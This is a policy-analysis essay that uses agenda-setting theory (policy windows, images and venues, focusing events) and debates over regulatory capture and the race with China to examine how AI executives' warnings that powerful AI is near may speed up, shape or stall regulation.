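# How AI executives' claims that powerful AI is near affect the chances of regulation

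## How issues reach lawmakers: policy windows, images and venues

Since 2023 the heads of the largest AI companies have told legislators, reporters and the public that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years or is already arriving. A public statement of this kind is an *imminence claim*. The people who make these claims often ask governments either to act or to stay out of the way, and observers disagree about whether the claims hasten or delay regulation. Judging that requires some understanding of how issues reach government and why most that do never lead to a law. Political scientists have studied both questions since the 1970s, mostly through American cases.

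The term "policy window" is used for two different things, so two seemingly contradictory statements from September 2026 can both be true. On 9 September, Chris Lehane (2026), chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the window was open "for now". A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut".

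### Three streams

The phrase "policy window" comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan who published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in health and transport, asking what they were working on and why. He found that solutions often existed before the problems people attached them to, contrary to the textbook order in which a government notices a problem, lists the options and picks one.

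Kingdon described three streams that run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government ought to fix. A worsening statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can prompt this, but many bad conditions are never seen that way. The policy stream holds the proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities, committee staffs and lobby groups draft, criticise and recombine them for years, and a proposal survives if it looks workable and affordable and does not offend the values of the people who must vote for it. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance among interest groups, elections and changes of personnel. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that even a newly appointed judge can set this stream moving.

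A policy window is a limited period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. His book, which popularised the term in policy studies, defines them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). Policy entrepreneurs invest time, money and reputation in a proposal they favour and wait for a problem to attach it to.

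One of Kingdon's own cases shows the sequence. By 1970 the costs of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes Congress had created five years earlier, were rising fast. Paul Ellwood, a physician in Minnesota, was promoting prepaid medical groups, which collect a fixed fee per member and so earn nothing from extra treatment. The Nixon administration, fairly new in office, wanted its own health proposal that did not look like another big federal programme. Early that year Ellwood pitched his idea to health officials under a new name, the health maintenance organisation. President Nixon endorsed it in 1971 and Congress passed an act in 1973. Without Ellwood, costs would still have risen, but the administration might well have chosen a different proposal.

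Policy windows open when problems or politics change, and seldom because somebody has thought of a better proposal. *Delphic oracles* (Zahariadis, 2016) distinguishes recurrent windows, which open around scheduled events such as national elections and budget negotiations, from episodic ones, which open after a court ruling or a natural catastrophe. An expiring statute also opens a predictable window, because Congress has to act by a known date and advocates can prepare for it.

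A policy window can close because legislators pass something minor and feel that they have dealt with the matter, because an attempt fails and nobody wants to spend more time on it, or because the event drops out of the news or the sympathetic official leaves. Often no proposal was ready. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution has to exist beforehand, because attention tends to shift suddenly to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone exploits them. National health insurance is Kingdon's example of a missed window. It looked likely when Jimmy Carter won the presidency in 1976, but it had got nowhere by the time he left office.

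Kingdon also distinguished between two agendas, which explains the September puzzle. The governmental agenda is the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention, and the decision agenda is the much shorter list of items on their way to a decision. A new problem or a shift in politics can put a subject on the governmental agenda by itself, but getting onto the decision agenda generally takes all three streams. In September 2026, Lehane had good evidence that AI was on the governmental agenda. Everett and Gold were instead asking whether a bill could pass with an election seven weeks away, and Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, had just reported that members did not agree on what to do. Lehane is also a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, an advocate who is partly trying to open a window by announcing that it is open.

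Analysts usually recognise a policy window by the law that passed during it. If no law passed, it is hard to tell whether a window closed unused or never existed, so an enthusiast for the theory can fit it to nearly any outcome afterwards. This weakness applies to any use of the framework on AI. The framework is more useful on the narrower question of how claims that AI is about to become very powerful affect lawmaking. It implies that such claims act mostly on the problem stream and don't supply a bill, votes or floor time.

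### Images and venues

Kingdon's account covers change over months and years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why policy on a subject barely moves for decades and then changes almost completely. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for the book that became *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they planned to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse. They counted and coded magazine and newspaper articles, congressional records, interest groups and regulatory data, and compared the trends year by year.

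A policy image is the prevailing public understanding of an issue, combining facts and emotional tone. A venue is a body with authority to decide on the issue, such as a committee, an agency, a state legislature or a court. While the image is favourable and a bit technical, most politicians have no reason to get involved. They leave the subject to one agency, one or two committees and the industry concerned, who deal with each other for years and make small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones called this arrangement a policy monopoly, and the image protects it. In the 1950s, for example, Americans associated pesticides with the end of malaria and of the housefly, so a legislator had little to gain by asking the Department of Agriculture hard questions about aerial spraying.

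The monopoly breaks when an issue's image and venue start to change each other. People who keep losing before one body have a motive to try another, which is called venue shopping, and they get a hearing more easily if they can describe the issue as part of the new body's remit. Agriculture committees handle pesticides as a farming matter, for example, while health officials and courts handle them as a cause of cancer. Once a second body holds hearings, reporters cover them, the coverage makes the image more negative, and a third body sees some advantage in joining. Each step makes the next more likely, so change comes in a burst. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, called the end point "subsystem collapse", when interests that do not support the industry can "intrude in the policy process in critical ways". The general theory later became known as punctuated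 equilibrium. Its main observation, according to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, is that the same government institutions produce both many small accommodations and a fair number of radical departures.

The authors distinguished two ways an issue can spread to a wider public. In a wave of criticism, attention brings in hostile venues and breaks up a policy monopoly. In a wave of enthusiasm, attention leads government to build institutions that promote the new thing, and those institutions may then run undisturbed for decades. More attention to AI therefore does not necessarily lead to stricter rules, and could instead lead to a well-funded agency that promotes it.

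Industries also shop for venues. Stan (2026) applied the idea to OpenAI in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Lehane praises state action, which he calls "reverse federalism", because Congress could later write the states' common rules into federal law. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a campaign group that may spend without limit) that is working for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

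### American nuclear power

Baumgartner and Jones worked out the case of civilian nuclear power most fully. It began with a wave of enthusiasm. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and a single overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills to both chambers. A 1954 act let private companies own reactors and told the commission to both promote and regulate the industry. The commission spent its attention and money mainly on weapons and promotion. In 1957 Congress capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The public had heard that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and hardly anyone outside the commission, the committee and the industry saw a reason to interfere.

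To measure nuclear power's image, Baumgartner and Jones coded the titles of magazine articles listed in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature* by whether someone in the industry would have been pleased to see them. Favourable titles were well ahead through the 1950s, but unfavourable ones overtook them around the end of the 1960s and stayed ahead. The shift came roughly a decade before the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which people often remember as the moment when Americans turned against nuclear power.

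The venues multiplied over the same years. Local opponents learned to use the public hearings that the commission had to hold before licensing a plant, and some of the commission's own scientists voiced doubts about emergency cooling. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about Maryland's Calvert Cliffs plant that the commission had made a mockery of its duty to review environmental effects, and ordered it to do those reviews properly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. In 1977 Congress stripped the Joint Committee of its powers and divided the subject among several ordinary committees, whose members had other loyalties. By then California had stopped approving new plants until the federal government found a way to dispose of the waste. The Supreme Court upheld that law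 in 1983 because the state had presented it as regulation of the economics of electricity, which was within its authority even where radiation safety was not.

As a result, American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973, and ordered no new ones for about thirty years after 1978.

Economics is a serious rival to image and venue as an explanation for the halt in American nuclear construction. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973, interest rates rose and construction ran far over budget. A paper from Ifri, the French institute of international relations, attributes the halt to "basic economic considerations, not just political obstacles", and notes that many other countries stopped building too, though their committees and courts are very different from the American ones. But politics was partly responsible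 for the costs. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied a sample of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and on the plants' costs. Cohen traced the effect to the regulators' inability to settle certain questions about how much risk society should accept. Opponents could raise those questions again at each new plant.

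The two explanations overlap, and nobody can divide the collapse neatly between them. The case establishes only that the tone of coverage had turned, and the friendly agency and committee were gone, before the famous accident. Congress never passed a law against nuclear power. The changed image had its effect through new regulators, lawsuits, delays and state rules, and anyone watching only for a big federal statute would have missed most of it.

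### Accidents, blame and boredom

Three Mile Island did matter, and Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) helps explain how. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time, so that insiders have no time to manage the story. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that events led to the most change where organised groups were ready to use them. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 ended a deadlock over oil-spill liability that had lasted some fourteen years, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Hurricanes have many victims but no comparable lobby for prevention, and they led to much less policy change.

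A claim that powerful AI is near fails Birkland's test on nearly every count. It is a forecast, the speaker chooses when to make it, and insiders usually hear it first. A senator can more easily put off responding to a forecast than to an oil spill. The claim might still have an effect later, because when an AI system does cause a visible accident, some people would already have a bill drafted and their audience would have partly expected the accident.

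Deborah Stone's 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, argued that political actors fight over the cause of a harm because the cause settles who must pay and who gets to intervene. The stories they tell differ in whether someone acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. If nobody did either, the harm is an accident, like an earthquake, and government's job is relief. If someone acted on purpose but didn't intend the harm, the story is one of carelessness or neglect, and it supports regulation. If they intended the harm, it supports punishment. In the fourth story, a person or machine carries out somebody else's will without choosing to. Stone listed "machines that run amok" among the accidents. A company accused of harm will generally try to present it as an accident, while its critics will try to present it as neglect. An AI executive who has publicly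 warned of a danger can hardly say later that no one foresaw it.

Public attention to an issue fades. Anthony Downs's 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology" divided the public life of an issue into five stages. At first the problem exists but only specialists care. The public then discovers it with alarm and is euphorically confident that society can fix it. People gradually realise what a fix would cost, interest declines, and the issue enters a long period of reduced attention. Downs added that the agencies and programmes created during the excitement tend to outlive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, tested part of this against the record of American government organisations and found that reorganisation peaked during the period of greatest public concern or in the one immediately after. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants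 regulation, because it means governments do act before interest fades, at least by setting up or rearranging agencies. The finding does not show whether those agencies then did anything useful. Claims that powerful AI is near have an additional problem, because they come with dates that pass.

### Three framings of the same claim

An imminence claim includes a capability and a time, even if both are loose. "AI will matter a great deal" does not qualify because it includes neither. Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, made an imminence claim when he predicted that AI would automate most of white-collar workers' tasks within a year to 18 months (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*).

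Speakers usually frame the forecast that powerful AI is near. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, define frames as interpretive schemas that structure how groups of people think, and describe "framing contests" in which professionals, users and journalists each push the frame they favour. They conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and again in 2023, and combined these with a computer analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts. One of the three main disputes they found was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They also warn that people default to particular frames, which makes a nuanced position hard to promote. Because the interviewees build AI rather than write laws, the study is better evidence about which frames are in circulation than about what legislators do with them.

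Three framings recur in what executives say to governments.

The *transformative* framing presents the coming AI as a change too large for ordinary policy to handle. OpenAI writes in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), "As we move toward superintelligence, incremental policy updates won't be enough," where superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. This framing could help create what Baumgartner and Jones call a wave of enthusiasm, though a big change can also alarm people.

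In the *inevitable* framing, the technology will come whatever any one company or country does. Lehane wrote that advanced capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", because models developed around the world will approach the same level. If a legislator accepts this entirely, powerful AI stops being a problem in Kingdon's sense and becomes a condition, like the weather. The legislator can then only try to adapt to it or help the country get there before a rival. In a softer version, the technology is coming, but its safeguards are still open to choice.

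In the *dangerous* framing, the AI now approaching could do grave harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" over the rapid rise of machine intelligence. The kind of harm matters as much as its size, because it suggests which venue would handle the issue. Angelo also recalled a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A labour committee would naturally take up that danger, whereas a warning about AI-designed pathogens would go to people who work on national security.

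Lehane's essay contains all three framings. Baumgartner and Jones held that every policy generates rival images but that the public focuses on one at a time. In their industrial cases, the rival images mostly came from rival camps. The nuclear industry and its agency supplied the hopeful image, while outsiders and a few dissenting scientists supplied the frightening one. AI fits the theory awkwardly because the same executives supply both images. They do not control which one a committee chair, a governor or a newspaper will pick up.

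## Four accounts of what an executive's claim does

Kingdon's framework implies that a claim that powerful AI is near acts mainly on the problem stream, but the claim could either push regulation forward or hold it back. There are four rival accounts of its effect. On the *informed-warning account*, legislators believe executives' warnings because the people who build AI know the most about it and have a commercial reason to keep quiet, and so a policy window opens. On the *capture account*, the window opens, but the companies then steer lawmakers towards rules that suit the companies. On the *futility account*, executives who call AI inevitable, or say that China will build it first, convince legislators that restraint is useless or even disloyal, and the window closes. On the *small-effect account*, executives' claims matter little compared with accidents, elections and legislative procedure.

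### Warnings from the people who build AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei complained that political institutions move too slowly to keep up with AI, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, so a legislature that revisits the subject every few years will be working from outdated information. Executives see new models before officials do, so their forecasts can alert government to a problem, as worsening statistics often did in Kingdon's cases.

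The other half of the argument is that these speakers have something to lose. Companies normally play down the dangers of their products. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, instead told senators in 2023 that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". In his essay, Amodei asked the government to impose tests on companies like his own, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Even a hostile opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, concedes that Amodei is "the ultimate insider" and that this makes audiences believe him.

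Some evidence also suggests that the executives believe their claims. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), rejects the theory that OpenAI only pretends to be building AI as capable as humans in order to inflate its value. OpenAI's founders set it up to build such AI, and most of the early staff joined because they believed in that goal.

But a warning may also serve a company's interest, because saying that a product could upend the world implies that it is extremely powerful, which investors and customers may like to hear. Axios expected critics to call Amodei's proposals a marketing ploy for this reason. And if legislators defer to insiders' expertise, they may defer to insiders who offer reassurance instead of warnings. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, research and civil society for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*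 (2024), and one of them described executives who use their standing as builders to argue that nobody who understands AI would be afraid of it.

### The capture argument

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its standard form in 1971. He held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). A large firm may gain from a rule that looks like a burden, because it can afford a licence, tests and a compliance department, while a start-up often cannot. AI meets three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, regulators know less than the firms, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

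David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", applied the theory to Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had written that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the post (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*; the DMV is the state office that licenses American drivers).

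The argument does not depend on the speaker being cynical. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses the economists' story of the bootleggers and the Baptists. Baptists campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from the bans. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists because the advocates can be entirely sincere and still help a company that wants fewer competitors.

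*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) offers a broader version, tracing the influence of large technology firms through each of Kingdon's streams. In the problem stream, the firms hire leading researchers, fund academic work and sponsor journalism, which encourages people to see technology as the answer to social problems. In the policy stream, they own the digital infrastructure, so proposals that use it look cheap and workable to officials. In the politics stream, they finance political actors, pay lobbyists and recruit former officials. Kingdon treated the streams as separate, but Khanal and colleagues argue that they lose their independence when the same few firms are active in all three.

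A follow-up by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, calls such firms "super policy entrepreneurs". Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore, in NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, that the team had expected more clashes between these firms and governments but found something closer to "symbiosis", because governments increasingly want to use the firms' AI. This work explains how a company could use a warning to its advantage. It is less useful for judging any particular warning, and it fits owners of search engines and social networks better than it fits Anthropic, which has neither.

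*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes Amodei's recent call for slower AI development, with outside evaluators working inside each leading company, common rules among companies in democratic countries and coordination with China. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay". In Karpf's view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic. A mandate for the testing that Anthropic already does, for instance, would cost its rivals more. Karpf also thinks Anthropic would drop the proposals if they got in its way.

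Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for evaluators. Karpf's best point in reply is that supervisors can sit inside banks only because the state requires it and can fine a bank that resists. Evaluators without that backing would need someone to pay them. If the money ultimately came from Anthropic's backers, they would not be independent, and if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earned, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. The objection is strong against voluntary monitoring but weaker against the compulsory tests that Amodei had asked for in June, so part of the disagreement is about who enforces the rules.

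A report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, identifies "the concentration of economic and political power" in technology companies as the core challenge of AI (quoted in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, 2024). An executive's warning about future AI does not reduce that concentration, and may increase it if the government responds by treating the same companies as its advisers.

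These critics disagree about whether capture would make regulation too strict or too weak. Sacks fears that Anthropic will get strict rules that crush small firms, while Karpf and AI Now fear that the industry will write mild rules for itself. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024, none of them with people then working at companies that develop general-purpose AI. Most of the interviewees worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. One expert said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers had not yet commercialised their products and so had no market position to protect. That second reason is weaker now, given that Karpf could point to two consecutive profitable quarters at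 Anthropic.

Evidence from news coverage agrees with the interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and 49 of the articles contained a narrative that justified the capture. The most common narratives were that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of articles) and that it is red tape (15 per cent). None of the eleven recurring narratives was a warning of danger, and the 27 mechanisms don't include exaggerating a danger, though "hyping technologies" and "ethics washing" come close. So the case Sacks describes, in which a company frightens the government into strict rules, hardly features in the largest count of AI capture so far.

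That count is weak evidence, however. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that researchers had assembled because the articles were about capture. The two people who labelled each article agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100 before they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues also say that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected regulation.

Anthropic has denied that it wants to keep small firms out. Clark replied to Sacks that working with start-ups had shown the company the importance of a single federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. A rule with that exemption could still hurt a rival of Anthropic's size, but it seems unlikely to crush a start-up. Amodei also called equating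 regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world", since many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a restraint on corporate power.

The accusation of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called it "a convenient line" for those in the White House who want AI to develop faster. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some companies and investors who complain of capture. Groups outside the industry might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens lawyers, teachers, health services and the media, which are all well organised and have reasons to want an AI agency that protects their work.

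Much of the argument is about definitions. Wei and colleagues call an outcome capture only if industry influence produced a policy that goes against the public interest. If a company lobbies out of self-interest for a safety test that protects people, that is influence but not capture. Critics therefore have to show that a rule goes against the public interest, not just that Anthropic would like it. By this standard, most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024.

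### How much a self-interested warning is worth

A self-interested warning can still be true. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will become dangerous within a few years, and then hears an executive say that it will. How far the senator should revise that estimate depends on how often executives would give such a warning if the danger were real, and how often they would give it if it were not.

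Say that they would warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings also bring investors, recruits and press. Out of 100 such situations, the danger is real in 20 and executives warn in 18 of those. It is absent in the other 80, and they warn in 48. The senator is in one of the 66 situations with a warning, and 18 of the 66 are dangerous:

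(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27 per cent

Now suppose that false warnings are costly, so that executives would give one only 10 per cent of the time. The 48 false warnings shrink to 8, and the estimate rises much further:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69 per cent

The executive may have used the same words in both cases, but saying them without believing them would have been more expensive in one case than in the other. Economists call a statement or act a *costly signal* if it would be expensive for someone who did not believe it. Delaying a profitable product would qualify, but publishing an essay costs very little.

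Even a warning that executives risked little by giving raised the senator's estimate from 20 to 27 per cent. Self-interest makes a warning uninformative only if executives would warn just as often whether or not the danger were real. With the first set of numbers, silence would be more informative than a warning. Executives stay quiet in 2 of the 20 dangerous situations and 32 of the 80 safe ones, so silence should lower the estimate to about 6 per cent. A second executive's warning adds some information, but not much if the two have the same incentives and read the same forecasts.

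A sincere warning can still be false, so Amodei's motives matter less than the usual argument about them suggests. Somebody who has believed for a decade that superhuman AI is coming would probably warn of it whether or not it was. Making a sacrifice to back up a warning helps to distinguish believers from salespeople, but a mistaken believer will make the sacrifice too. To bring the rate of false warnings down to 10 per cent, the senator would also want evidence that outsiders can check.

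Whether a warning should change the senator's vote depends on the stakes. If a safeguard means giving up 3 units and would certainly prevent a loss of 10, it is worth having once the chance of danger passes 30 per cent. A warning that requires little sacrifice from the executive leaves the senator just short of that threshold, while one that requires a large sacrifice takes the senator well past it. If the safeguard means giving up only 1 unit, the senator should have supported it before hearing either warning. All of these numbers are invented, and no one has measured how often AI executives would warn if there were no danger.

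### Inevitability and the race with China

The futility account is about claims that discourage a response, unlike the warnings discussed so far, which invite one. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found three beliefs that both industry witnesses and senators expressed: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests.

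William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put it back. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, compared the industry to a gold rush and said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". By Leach's account, Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He still did not expect a pause, although two of the witnesses before him, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter that called for one.

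Leach treats the senators as taking up the industry's ideas, but the order of events does not always fit. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third, and either could have picked up such a common phrase anywhere. The hearings show that legislators and executives shared a belief, but not which group got it from the other.

The race with China makes regulation a question of loyalty, because anyone who proposes a limit on American AI has to explain why it would not help Beijing. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said executives "regularly claim" to policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an arms race. In *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook*, SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, interprets the arms-race metaphor as a call not to stop the firms or pause to think about risk. Taeihagh also sees the rivalry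 making both governments less willing to regulate their own companies.

Boine traces where the race story came from. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. By 2018 *Wired* was writing about an AI cold war. In 2021 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that America was unprepared. China's plan had not mentioned the United States, and several countries were publishing similar plans at the time.

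Boine argues that once officials thought of AI as a cold war, export controls and investment restrictions felt natural, and cooperation on AI safety seemed "naive or even dangerous". This view also tended to be self-fulfilling, since American efforts to contain China gave China more reason to race.

Boine's history complicates the futility account, because the race story produced a lot of legislation. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, included $52 billion in subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing. Baumgartner and Jones would call this a wave of enthusiasm. If the futility account is right, talk of a race makes limits on AI companies less likely but subsidies and controls on foreigners more likely, so counting all AI laws together would hide the effect.

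One good reply is that believing a pause is impossible is different from believing regulation is impossible. Blumenthal was chairing hearings with titles such as "Principles for Regulation" when he dismissed the pause. The other is that an executive can claim powerful AI is near without claiming that it is inevitable or that there is a race to build it. Amodei says powerful AI is close, but he wants to slow it down and proposes to coordinate with China. Karpf, who otherwise has little patience for Amodei, agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

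### Events, elections and institutional rules

Most of the support for the small-effect account comes from the older research on agendas, particularly Birkland's on disasters and Kingdon's on elections. Everett and Gold's report that the approaching midterms had left almost no chance of action in Congress also fits this account.

Birhane and colleagues note that in other industries, rules and enforcement have often followed tragedies. Thalidomide, an inadequately tested drug, caused thousands of deaths and birth defects and became a turning point in the regulation of medicines. An accident can also undo regulatory capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, investigators found that staff of the agency responsible for offshore drilling had accepted gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026)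 recounts how the Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

Boine's history of the European Union's AI Act contains similar evidence. The Act's original list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, policing and migration, closely matches earlier scandals. Amazon had built a recruiting tool that penalised women's CVs, and the Dutch tax authority, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators discovered that their draft did not fit a system with so many uses. The scandals and the launch explain much of the Act's development without reference to executives' claims.

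When legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, there was little evidence yet of harm from systems like ChatGPT, so they turned to people with a theory that models become more capable, and so more dangerous, as developers train them with more computation. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic arithmetic operations. Boine attributes the idea to researchers and advocates concerned with AI safety, who shared many beliefs with the leading companies. So a forecast can reach a statute through intermediaries, in a form that no executive dictated. Boine's evidence is mainly the close fit between the theory and the text. That fit is suggestive, but it would be the same if the legislators had simply wanted a convenient number.

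The deeper reply is that events need interpretation. AlphaGo only played a board game and harmed nobody, but it contributed to a national strategy because influential people compared it to Sputnik. Companies also produce some of the events. Khanal and colleagues classify the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, and OpenAI chose when to launch it. An analyst who credits every law to "events" therefore counts some of executives' own actions and interpretations as events.

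### Five links between a claim and a law

Comparing the accounts fairly requires dividing the path from claim to law into five steps, each of which can fail even if the others succeed.

The first link is *attention*. Reporters and officials spend more time on AI than they would have without the claim, which shows up in coverage, hearings and questions to ministers. The second is *uptake*, where officials repeat the claim or its framing as their own reason for acting or refusing to act. The third is *venue*, where a new body takes up the issue because of the claim, or takes it over from another. The fourth is *content*, where the wording of a proposal changes to reflect the claim or the speaker's requests. The fifth is *adoption*, where the proposal becomes binding, or it fails because of the claim.

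Timing matters at every link, as the genie example shows. A senator who used a phrase before an executive did cannot have learned it from that executive. What would have happened without the executive's claim matters too. If hearings on AI were already increasing every month, one more after Amodei's essay is little evidence that the essay had an effect.

| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
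|---|---|---|
| Informed warning | Officials with no earlier interest cite an executive's warning when they sponsor a binding rule, and no accident or scandal explains the timing | Coverage and hearings increase after a warning, but officials dismiss it as salesmanship or never draft anything |
| Capture | Successive drafts move towards what the speaker's company requested, at the expense of the public or of smaller firms | The final rule contains duties that the company fought, or independent experts had already asked for the same rule |
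| Futility | Officials who once favoured restraint cite inevitability or China when they abandon it | Officials talk about a race and vote for limits anyway, or talked about it before executives did |
| Small effect | Laws follow accidents, elections, court rulings and deadlines, whatever executives have been saying | A binding rule follows a warning with no such event nearby, and its text reflects the warning |

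Some observations fit more than one account. If Congress passed the safety tests that Anthropic wants, that would be consistent with both informed warning and capture. Telling the two apart would require knowing who had asked for the tests earlier, what they cost Anthropic and whether someone outside the industry runs them. The absence of a law is even harder to interpret. A senator who never wanted to regulate can cite China as the reason, and the public record will look the same as if an executive had changed the senator's mind. Private correspondence, earlier drafts or a record of the senator's previous position might distinguish the two cases.

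Each account can also be right about a different link in the chain from claim to regulation. Warnings might draw attention to a bill, while lobbyists shape its content and an election decides whether it passes. A study of that bill that counted only hearings would then favour the informed-warning account, and one that counted only statutes would favour the small-effect account.

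## What the executives have said and asked for since 2023

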